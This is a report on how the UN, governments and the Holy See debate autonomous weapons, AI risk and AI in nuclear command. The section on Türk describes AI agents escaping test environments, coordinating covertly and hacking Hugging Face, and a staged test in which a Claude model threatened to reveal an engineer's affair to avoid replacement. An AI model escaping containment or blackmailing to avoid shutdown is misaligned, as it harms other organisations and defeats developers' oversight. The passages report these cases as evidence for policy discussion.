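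Guterres's case against autonomous weapons changed little in these years. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", according to Ada Derana's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025), and asked for human control in every use of force. On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference agreed to further talks, he told the Council that killer robots "must have no place in our future", according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He had come to treat AI as a matter of survival, but he still opposed the weapons on moral and legal grounds.

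### Türk and the AI that escapes its tests

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. In his speech, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he shared the concern of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". His examples of AI that is too powerful were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers so that they don't switch it off.

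He did not name the cases he had in mind, but both kinds of behaviour have occurred. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of the company's test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The blackmail happened in a staged test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2025. Anthropic had given a Claude model the role of an assistant at an invented company, with emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

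The two cases support Türk's warning to different degrees. The escape was a real attack on another organisation, and it showed that the agents could get past their developers' barriers. The blackmail showed that a model may act against its developers when it has a reason and an opportunity, but the engineer was fictional and the model didn't need to be especially powerful to write a threatening email. Both cases are evidence that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within limits, though neither shows that AI could endanger the species. That evidence is enough to justify most of what Türk asked for, which was red lines agreed by the countries that host or supply AI companies, independent verification of what the companies do, and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

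Türk discussed autonomous weapons in a separate part of the speech, about wars. He was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons in the field too. He joined the calls for an urgent ban on these weapons, while for AI in general he wanted safeguards and outside checks.

He put much of the blame on private interests. "A handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, he said, and delay benefited only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers". He also promised to expose the business interests that fuel wars. A week later, in an open letter quoted in UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". The letter describes the race towards more powerful AI as a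 step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". This is looser than his speech, because it could cover anything from unemployment to extinction. His office's list of the risks, as Reuters reported it, was fairly mild. Farge, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, mentions disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems.

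### What governments told the Security Council

The Security Council has debated AI at least five times since July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that in the first debate China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. SpaceWar quotes him on strategic stability, the balance that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, and on who is accountable for "lethal decisions on the battlefield".

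The Security Council debate of 24 September 2025 was unusually broad. South Korea, which called it, circulated a note that grouped chatbots and similar models with software that advises commanders and AI-enabled weapons. President Lee Jae Myung reminded the Council that the UN's central concern at its founding was how to manage nuclear weapons, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* reports. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, expected the world to be "flooded with super-powerful AI" and recommended resilience, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Resilience means preparing for a danger that governments no longer try to prevent, and it needs no treaty. Guterres renewed his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a split over whether governments should regulate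 AI centrally or each in its own way.

According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials had earlier refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but first explicitly rejected global governance in the Council debate that day. Before this shift, the United States had helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

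France called the fourth debate, on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and it invited the heads of several AI companies. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who believes that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both asked governments for safeguards.

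The clearest warnings about human survival came from people who build the technology. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, found these warnings more believable because the developers were admitting that governments could not rely on companies to prevent a disaster. His argument has some merit, because a company that slows down alone will probably lose customers to its competitors, so even a selfish director might prefer a rule that slows everyone. But large companies can also afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller ones out of the market.

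The following table combines Borenstein and Peltz's account with *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

| Government | Main point on 23 September 2026 | Who should set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks | All states together, within the UN |
| United Kingdom | The company heads' warnings are right | Governments, with a single set of global standards that Britain would pursue in the G20 |
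| China | Development and security deserve equal weight | States, through closer international cooperation |
| Russia | Human control over AI comes first | Each state for itself, with talks between governments by consensus |
| United States | Worries about control are no reason to pause or constrain development | No new global structure |

Russia and Guterres both ask for human control, but Guterres wants a common rule that binds every state, while the Russian delegate, Alexander Lepkin, wanted each government to decide what control requires. Lepkin's approach would allow a state to approve its own weapons and declare them under control. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. That position would let the United States take part in every debate while opposing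 any result.

None of these debates had led to a Council resolution on AI, as far as public reports up to early December 2026 show, because the United States, Russia and China can each veto one. The most practical agreement of that September was a narrow one on AI incidents, which the United States and China made outside the UN. The General Assembly has shown more interest. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in its 2026 general debate, up from five statements four years earlier. In that debate, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine predicted that AI would decide "what happens on the battlefield" and wanted peace before that happened. Ukraine has good reasons to fear these weapons, but also to use them while it is under attack.

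### The summits that left weapons out

In November 2023, before most of these debates took place, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was easy to sign because it committed them only to study the risks together, encourage companies to test their models and meet again. Its examples of danger are cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, and it does not deal with autonomous weapons.

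At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers referred more specifically to "severe risks" from models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons or might evade human oversight. They proposed to define thresholds beyond which such risks would be unacceptable. China did not sign that statement. The Paris declaration of February 2025 was mainly about access, jobs and sustainability, and did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophe. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign it. The summits' names also reflected the change in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

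The summit texts place no limits on the weapons of the governments that signed them. During the Paris summit, France presented a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, but only some participants supported it. Military AI has its own series of summits, which began in The Hague in 2023 and also produces non-binding texts.

Experts at the weapons talks in Geneva discuss whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do and whether the weapon can tell a civilian from a soldier, but not whether a general-purpose model might deceive its operators. They leave that question out because the CCW covers weapons, and because many autonomous weapons use software too simple to deceive anyone.

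This division of labour gives the experts in Geneva a subject narrow enough for a treaty, and it lets governments that would never discuss their arsenals share what they learn from testing chatbots. But the two technologies may be combined. An army might use a general-purpose model to direct a fleet of drones, and the model might ignore an order to stop, much as models have got around restrictions in tests. The drafters in Geneva would ask whether the commander could have foreseen this. A national safety institute might have tested the civilian version of the model for this behaviour, but probably not the version the army used. South Korea's 2025 debate was one of the few occasions when governments considered both technologies together. The Council separated them again in the autumn of 2026, with a meeting on advanced AI in September and another on war, drones and AI in November.

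### The Holy See on dignity, survival and profit

The Holy See has opposed autonomous weapons since the first CCW meeting of experts in May 2014, when its delegate argued that life-and-death decisions require human qualities such as compassion. Its diplomats have since asked for a legally binding instrument and a moratorium on the weapons until governments negotiate one. Heyns had asked for a moratorium in 2013, but most governments that want a treaty no longer mention one.

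Pope Francis gave the fullest version of the moral argument in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He wrote that an autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject, because moral judgment is more than a complex set of algorithms. He also used the idea of "loss of control" in an unusual way, writing that by trying to overcome every limit through technology, "we risk losing control over ourselves". In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

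*Antiqua et nova*, a note that the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published in January 2025, repeats that sentence. It adds that machines that kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers therefore fear the technology could "threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself".

The weak part of this passage is its claim about a small step, because somebody would first have to build a swarm like the one in "Slaughterbots". Researchers who worry about extinction mostly mean AI that acts on its own against human interests, which is a different danger from an obedient swarm. However, *Antiqua et nova* carefully attributes the fear of extinction to researchers, as Guterres had done in 2023, and then calls the misuse of AI by malicious people the more immediate concern.

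The note objects that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI and could manipulate them for their own gain. It also uses Francis's term "technocratic paradigm" for the belief that technology alone can solve every problem, and says this belief tends to put efficiency ahead of dignity. It warns that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and could set off a destabilising arms race.

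Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI poses "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". In his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace, he accused political and military leaders of avoiding responsibility by leaving decisions about life and death to machines, and he blamed large private economic and financial interests for pushing states in that direction. In the usual race argument, described earlier as a game, governments build weapons because they fear their rivals or hope to outdo them. In Leo's account, private interests also profit from the race and want it to continue. If he is right, a treaty that removed the fear would still face opposition from the companies that sell the weapons.

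In May 2026 Leo called on the world to "disarm" AI. The word covers two requests. The literal one is for governments to keep AI out of weapons that choose their own targets, and the broader one is to curb the pursuit of profit and power through AI. If that pursuit is part of the problem, a ban on such weapons would leave most of the problem in place, because companies and states would still compete for power through civilian AI. The Holy See argues that an army that lets a machine kill treats its victims as less than human, that the pursuit of power and profit tempts leaders to accept this, and that the same pursuit could lead them to build something that threatens everyone. The first claim does not depend on the other two, and the Holy See's diplomats have pressed it longest in Geneva.

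Catholic organisations have also spread this message. At a peace meeting in Assisi in October 2026, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia warned that technology was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it (Asagiri, 2026, *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint*). The AI researcher Tiziana Catarci raised the more practical problem there that an operator may approve a machine's recommendation without understanding it or being able to challenge it. A rule that only requires a person's approval could therefore leave the decision with the machine.

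### What a warning costs

A critic could reply that Guterres and the pope risk little by issuing such warnings. Guterres had no weapons to give up, the pope has no defence industry to protect, and speaking about humanity makes them look wise whatever happens next. People usually find a statement more convincing when the speaker has something to lose by making it. If the United States offered to give up a weapon it had already built, Russia would learn something about American intentions, but it learns nothing about them when Guterres asks both countries to give up theirs. The major powers can ignore him, and CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) observes that they increasingly bypassed the UN during his decade in office.

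The critic could add that the speakers fail to distinguish between different dangers. Guterres put AI and inequality on the same list of existential threats. Türk's letter extended existential risk to every part of life, while his office talked about disrupted services. A minister hearing this cannot tell whether the UN is warning about extinction, unemployment or a drone strike on a village, and each needs a different policy.

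Speakers without an arsenal can be useful in arms-control talks because they have no military lead to protect. When a military power proposes a ban, its rivals look for a hidden advantage, as Gromyko did with Baruch's plan and the Americans did with Gromyko's. The pope's proposals don't raise that suspicion. In a stag hunt, where each government would hold back if it expected the others to do so, a neutral speaker can help by giving all of them the same proposal and the same date. The General Assembly took note of Guterres's call for treaty negotiations, and governments set up a scientific panel on AI two years after he had welcomed calls for a new UN body. These results are small, and nobody can show that his speeches produced them. The method is also limited because a common date, such as the 2026 deadline, helps only governments that want to keep it.

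Despite the charge of confusion, Guterres and Türk were clearer in proposing remedies than in describing the threats. Both wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but for advanced AI they asked for testing, accountability and outside checks. A diplomat in Geneva who disregarded every mention of existential risk would still know what treaty they wanted and why. But few people read a speech as closely as a diplomat does. Associated Press' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) introduced the General Assembly of 2026 to readers as "killer robots versus super intelligence". When the two subjects are presented together, a government can answer the warnings about AI by rejecting global governance, without explaining why its army should be free to let a drone choose whom to kill.

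## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

An error by military AI could kill the most people in the least time if it occurred in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is the network of satellites, radars, computers, radio links and people through which a government learns of a nuclear attack and orders its own missiles to fire. The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. An AI system could cause a catastrophe by giving a wrong answer that a few people believe at a bad moment, even if it never escapes its developers' control.

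### From a satellite to a launch order

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. Some governments want to be able to fire their own missiles before the incoming ones land, a policy called launch on warning. To do so, they would have to complete five steps within the incoming missiles' flight time.

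| Step | What happens | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Recognise missiles in the sensor data | The software labels something harmless as a missile |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine the data and estimate the probability of an attack | Officers accept the estimate without checking it |
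| Advice | Commanders brief the leader | Predict the enemy's next move and rank the responses | The ranking makes one response look like the only sensible one |
| Transmission | Coded orders go out to the crews | Route messages around damaged links and detect intruders | A false or altered order gets through |
| Launch | Crews check the codes and fire | Replace the crews | Nobody is left to refuse |

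Computers have helped with most of these steps for decades. According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), nuclear states already use some AI techniques in these systems, but today's deep-learning models present a much larger challenge. Engineers wrote the rules of older programs and can trace an error to a specific rule. A deep-learning model derives its rules from examples, and because hardly any real examples of nuclear attacks exist, developers have to rely on simulations. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, writes that experts also fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty launch.

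Governments have been least willing to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it would monitor for nuclear explosions and check whether the high command was still in contact. As far as is publicly known, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision to launch. Such automation can look attractive because leaders who are sure that their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

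### The alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported it as a false alarm.

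He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. The ground radars had picked up nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But the moment was dangerous, because relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov applied common sense about how wars start, which the satellite software lacked. Developers could build that reasoning into a modern system as a rule, but the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

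### When a better system is more dangerous

Even a good warning system needs a sceptical operator. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. In a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real.

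If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The officer is then right to take it much more seriously, although about one such alarm in eleven is still false.

Suppose AI reduces false alarms to one day in 100,000. About ten in eleven alarms on ordinary days would still be false, but false alarms would occur only once in about 270 years, and no officer on duty would have seen one. The danger depends on how often false alarms happen and how likely people are to act on them. If crews believed one false alarm in 100 under the old system and believe one in five under the new one, the new system is twice as dangerous, even though it produces a tenth as many false alarms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence.

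These numbers are invented, and training could keep crews sceptical. They illustrate how accuracy is a benefit but also leads people to stop checking. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) finds more generally that many of the risks and benefits of AI in this field are closely connected.

AI's speed could also either shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide. Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, lists the acceleration of decisions to "machine speed" among the dangers. But software that assesses an alarm in ten seconds instead of three minutes could give a president almost three more minutes to think. Whether the president gets those minutes depends on the military's plans, because commanders may demand an earlier decision instead. AI outside the command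 system could also shorten the time. If one country's software became good at finding another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and prepare to fire sooner.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only that decision, and they signed no treaty.

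The United States, the United Kingdom and France have made a broader commitment. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three on 31 October, promises human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States therefore kept the commitment after its change of president that January. India told the First Committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

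The difference in wording matters in a case like Petrov's. If a program had replaced him and passed the alarm to the Soviet leadership as a confirmed attack, a human would still have decided whether to launch. Biden and Xi's statement would permit that arrangement. The American, British and French wording probably would not, since assessing an alarm is part of informing the decision. However, the three governments can decide for themselves which actions are "critical".

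Russia has been more reluctant. The General Assembly's resolution on the subject cites promises by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia.

### The resolution of 2025

Mexico wrote that resolution and consulted other governments on it from July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with Mexico. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* lists Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland among the later sponsors. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* reports that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command that autumn. It quotes Mozambique's warning that most existing safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

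The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes dangers much like those in the Petrov case. It mentions distorted information, shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs, any of which could contribute to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated these weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that rule out autonomous decisions to use them, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

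This resolution refers to human survival, which the resolutions on autonomous weapons do not. Its preamble recalls that in 1978 the Assembly asked states to prevent nuclear war and "ensure that the survival of humankind is not endangered". Here too, the danger to humanity comes from nuclear weapons rather than from AI itself.

The Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). That is 69% of the states that took part. On the same day, 93% of those voting supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, even though it pointed towards treaty negotiations and Mexico's did not. All the nuclear weapon states opposed Mexico's resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*,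 2026).

The states that objected to Mexico's text did so over AI and over who should discuss it. Few of them disputed that nuclear war threatens humanity. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said they were well aware of "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", although they rejected other resolutions for implying that any use of nuclear weapons would have such consequences. India accepted that nuclear use could threaten the survival of humankind.

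The three Western powers complained that the resolution said too little about the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some basis, because the text mentions benefits for disarmament and its verification but not, for example, more reliable warning systems. Australia and Switzerland made similar criticisms but still voted in favour. Japan, which also wanted a better balance, abstained. India also abstained, arguing that AI could improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

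Russia's objections, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), went further. Its delegate called the resolution premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control. He wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions is fair, given how much the existing promises differ. But Russia put human control first when the Security Council debated AI in 2026, so it can't consider the term too vague to use.

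The United States gave another reason when it voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general. It had supported a similar text the year before, but this time, Klare reports, it warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". That description fits Mexico's resolution poorly, because Mexico had assured the committee that its text would create no new process or mechanism and would cost the UN nothing.

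Some supporters thought Mexico had conceded too much. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers still did not support it. Iran, echoing the race argument, accused certain states of putting technological advantage ahead of collective security. Switzerland worried instead that one paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. In most of the scenarios above, an AI error could lead to a nuclear incident only if a person believed it.

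Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has nevertheless established an important platform for discussion, and the Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more guarded, arguing that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve. That divide was visible again on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons used a conference to call on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

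### Why the promise is easier to make here

Leaders give up very little by promising to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Few want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, and the promise still allows their armed forces to use AI in satellites, radars and planning. Each government also benefits if its rivals keep the same promise. An accidental Chinese launch, for example, would be a disaster for Americans regardless of US policy.

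Autonomous drones differ from nuclear command because autonomy makes them more useful in battle. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and one operator can't closely supervise hundreds of drones at once. An army that promises to keep a human in control of every attack may lose to one that doesn't. Governments are readier to promise human control over nuclear weapons partly because far more people are at risk, but also because the promise requires them to give up less.

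Control over the wording helps explain why the same governments would make a promise and then refuse to support a resolution about it. A government that makes its own promise chooses the words, decides what they mean and can change them later. The resolution covers whole command systems and calls on governments to publish their policies, and the yearly debate gives states without nuclear weapons a chance to question them. None of the nuclear powers gave this reason, but it fits Russia's wish to keep the discussion mainly among nuclear-armed states.

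### Could anyone check?

Other countries have almost no way to verify that a government is keeping such a promise. They might never detect a change to secret software, which weakens restraint in the race game described earlier. Governments also have a good reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector who understood a country's command system well enough to confirm human control might also learn how to disable it.

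An inspector could confirm that officers were present in a bunker but couldn't tell whether they had enough time and independent information to reject the computer's advice. A better test would be to insert realistic false alarms into exercises and record how often the crews caught them. Governments could do this without showing anyone their software. Their rivals would have to take the published results on trust, but each government would at least learn whether its own officers were in control.

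Governments may hide an automatic launch system even though a secret one can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so verification still matters. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the outside world learned of it only after the country had collapsed. Outsiders could compare the policies that the General Assembly wants governments to publish with later leaks, accidents or testimony from former officers, but the policies would not reveal a similar system while it was in use.

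## The United States and Russia: existing law is enough, and falling behind is the danger

The United States has promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it opposes a treaty that would require human control over other weapons. Its diplomats argue that autonomy can spare civilians, that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that states can't sensibly ban weapons they haven't defined. Russia also opposes a treaty but puts more weight on each state's right to decide for itself. Neither government presents autonomous weapons as a threat to humanity. Since 2025, Washington has increasingly described the danger as falling behind a rival.

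### Weapons that spare civilians

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group in Geneva, lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians. Munitions could disarm themselves if they missed. Software could search hours of surveillance video and alert a commander to people near a target. It could also estimate the effects of a strike in minutes, so that planners had time to choose a smaller bomb or a different angle. A weapon that guided itself could hit its target with fewer and smaller warheads. Finally, a robot could scout ahead of a patrol, and it would not have to shoot back as quickly as soldiers under fire, who have little time to check who else is there.

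On this view, civilians die because soldiers lack information, miss their targets or act in haste, and machines can help with all three. The paper adds that armies also have a selfish reason to want accuracy, since a bomb that misses is wasted. A ban might therefore leave civilians facing cruder weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS argued similarly in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons because of the faults of existing technology, when the sensors that help a car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon do the same.

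The American examples are weaker than the argument. The most famous is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people chose that target and aimed the lasers, and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomy exclude laser-guided munitions. Another example is an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to find the aircraft the pilot meant to hit. Both examples concern accuracy against a target a person has selected, and almost nobody in Geneva wants to ban such weapons.

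Two examples come closer to autonomy. The CBU-105 bomb releases submunitions that use sensors to search for tanks and armoured vehicles and fire at them. The land-based Phalanx gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Yet the American delegation had already told the CCW, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), that defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis are not lethal autonomous weapons. The United States was therefore citing a defensive system as evidence of what autonomy can do for civilians, while keeping such systems out of anything a treaty might regulate. The two positions may be consistent, because the 2018 paper is about "emerging technologies in the area of" these weapons, a wider subject than the weapons themselves.

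The exclusion leaves out some of the best-documented failures. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

Without confirmed autonomous attacks, neither side can use evidence from more recent wars to settle whether machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody. Reports that fully autonomous Russian drones killed three Ukrainians in August 2026 were also unconfirmed when the UN's human rights chief raised them.

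More accurate weapons also do not guarantee fewer deaths. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack and the army then attacks three times as often, the total rises by half. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that the army had used software to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If the account is right, the software was a decision-support tool and not an autonomous weapon, but the army used it to increase the number of targets, through the sort of data processing that the American paper recommends. The effect of such tools on civilians depends on officers' orders, which is partly what the United States argues too.

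### Law, definitions and cheating

In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called the laws of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Whatever weapon an army uses, these laws forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The United States answers the accountability argument by saying that the obligations fall on states and people. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) said that "smart" weapons therefore can't violate the law any more than "dumb" ones can. In the American view, a commander remains responsible for using a weapon that selects its own targets, and talk of machines making decisions obscures this. The United States (2019) also suggested that the technology could make it easier to investigate possible violations, presumably because a machine can keep a better record than a frightened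 soldier.

American diplomats judge whether a human is in charge by whether the machine carries out the intention of its commander and operators, which the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) calls the key issue. This test is clear when a commander has picked out a particular ship, but harder to apply when a weapon attacks specific targets that the operator did not know about when switching it on, a use described in the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). For example, a commander may intend to destroy any enemy tank in a valley, but cannot intend or forbid an attack on a tank parked beside a school if nobody knows it is there.

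Under existing law, a commander who can't foresee the civilian harm should not launch the attack. Critics object that the law doesn't specify how large an area, or how many hours of unsupervised searching, would make the harm unforeseeable. They want a treaty to set limits on area and time in advance.

The American delegation has also thought it too early to decide on a treaty. It told the expert group in *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) that "form must follow function", meaning that states should agree on the substance before choosing a treaty, a declaration or another form. But at the same September 2020 meeting, states from Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Latin America argued for a legally binding instrument, and several found the group's eleven guiding principles insufficient, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

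Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in the summer of 2026, warns that the term "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse its variants. But the Pentagon has used its own definition since 2012, which suggests that a government can regulate these weapons before everyone agrees on what they are.

The last American argument is that a ban would bind only the states that obey it. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on AI opposed a global prohibition partly because nobody could verify compliance and because the commission expected Russian or Chinese commitments to be empty. This objection is serious because software is hard to inspect. However, Pentagon rules already bind American forces and nobody else, so a treaty with the same content would add no new limits for the United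 States and might restrain some of its rivals. Washington would lose the freedom to rewrite or waive the rules on its own, which it has been doing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. The department must also test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it.

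The same missile could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on who selects the target. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and the missile then finds and hits them. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the directive does not count choosing a type of target as selecting a target.

The Pentagon normally requires two rounds of approval for autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before a military unit can use them, though many systems are exempt. Each round involves three senior officials, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

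| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Missile that hits tanks an operator has picked out | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | No |
| System that disables equipment without physical or lethal force | No |
| Landmine | No, the directive doesn't apply |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any soldiers it finds | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need |

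The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack, though even people inside the American military have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise every engagement, and calls the colonel "simply wrong". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official similarly said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which fits the text only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

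It is hard to tell how well the reviews work. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or every proposed weapon was exempt. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little about how it applied the rules or to which weapons.

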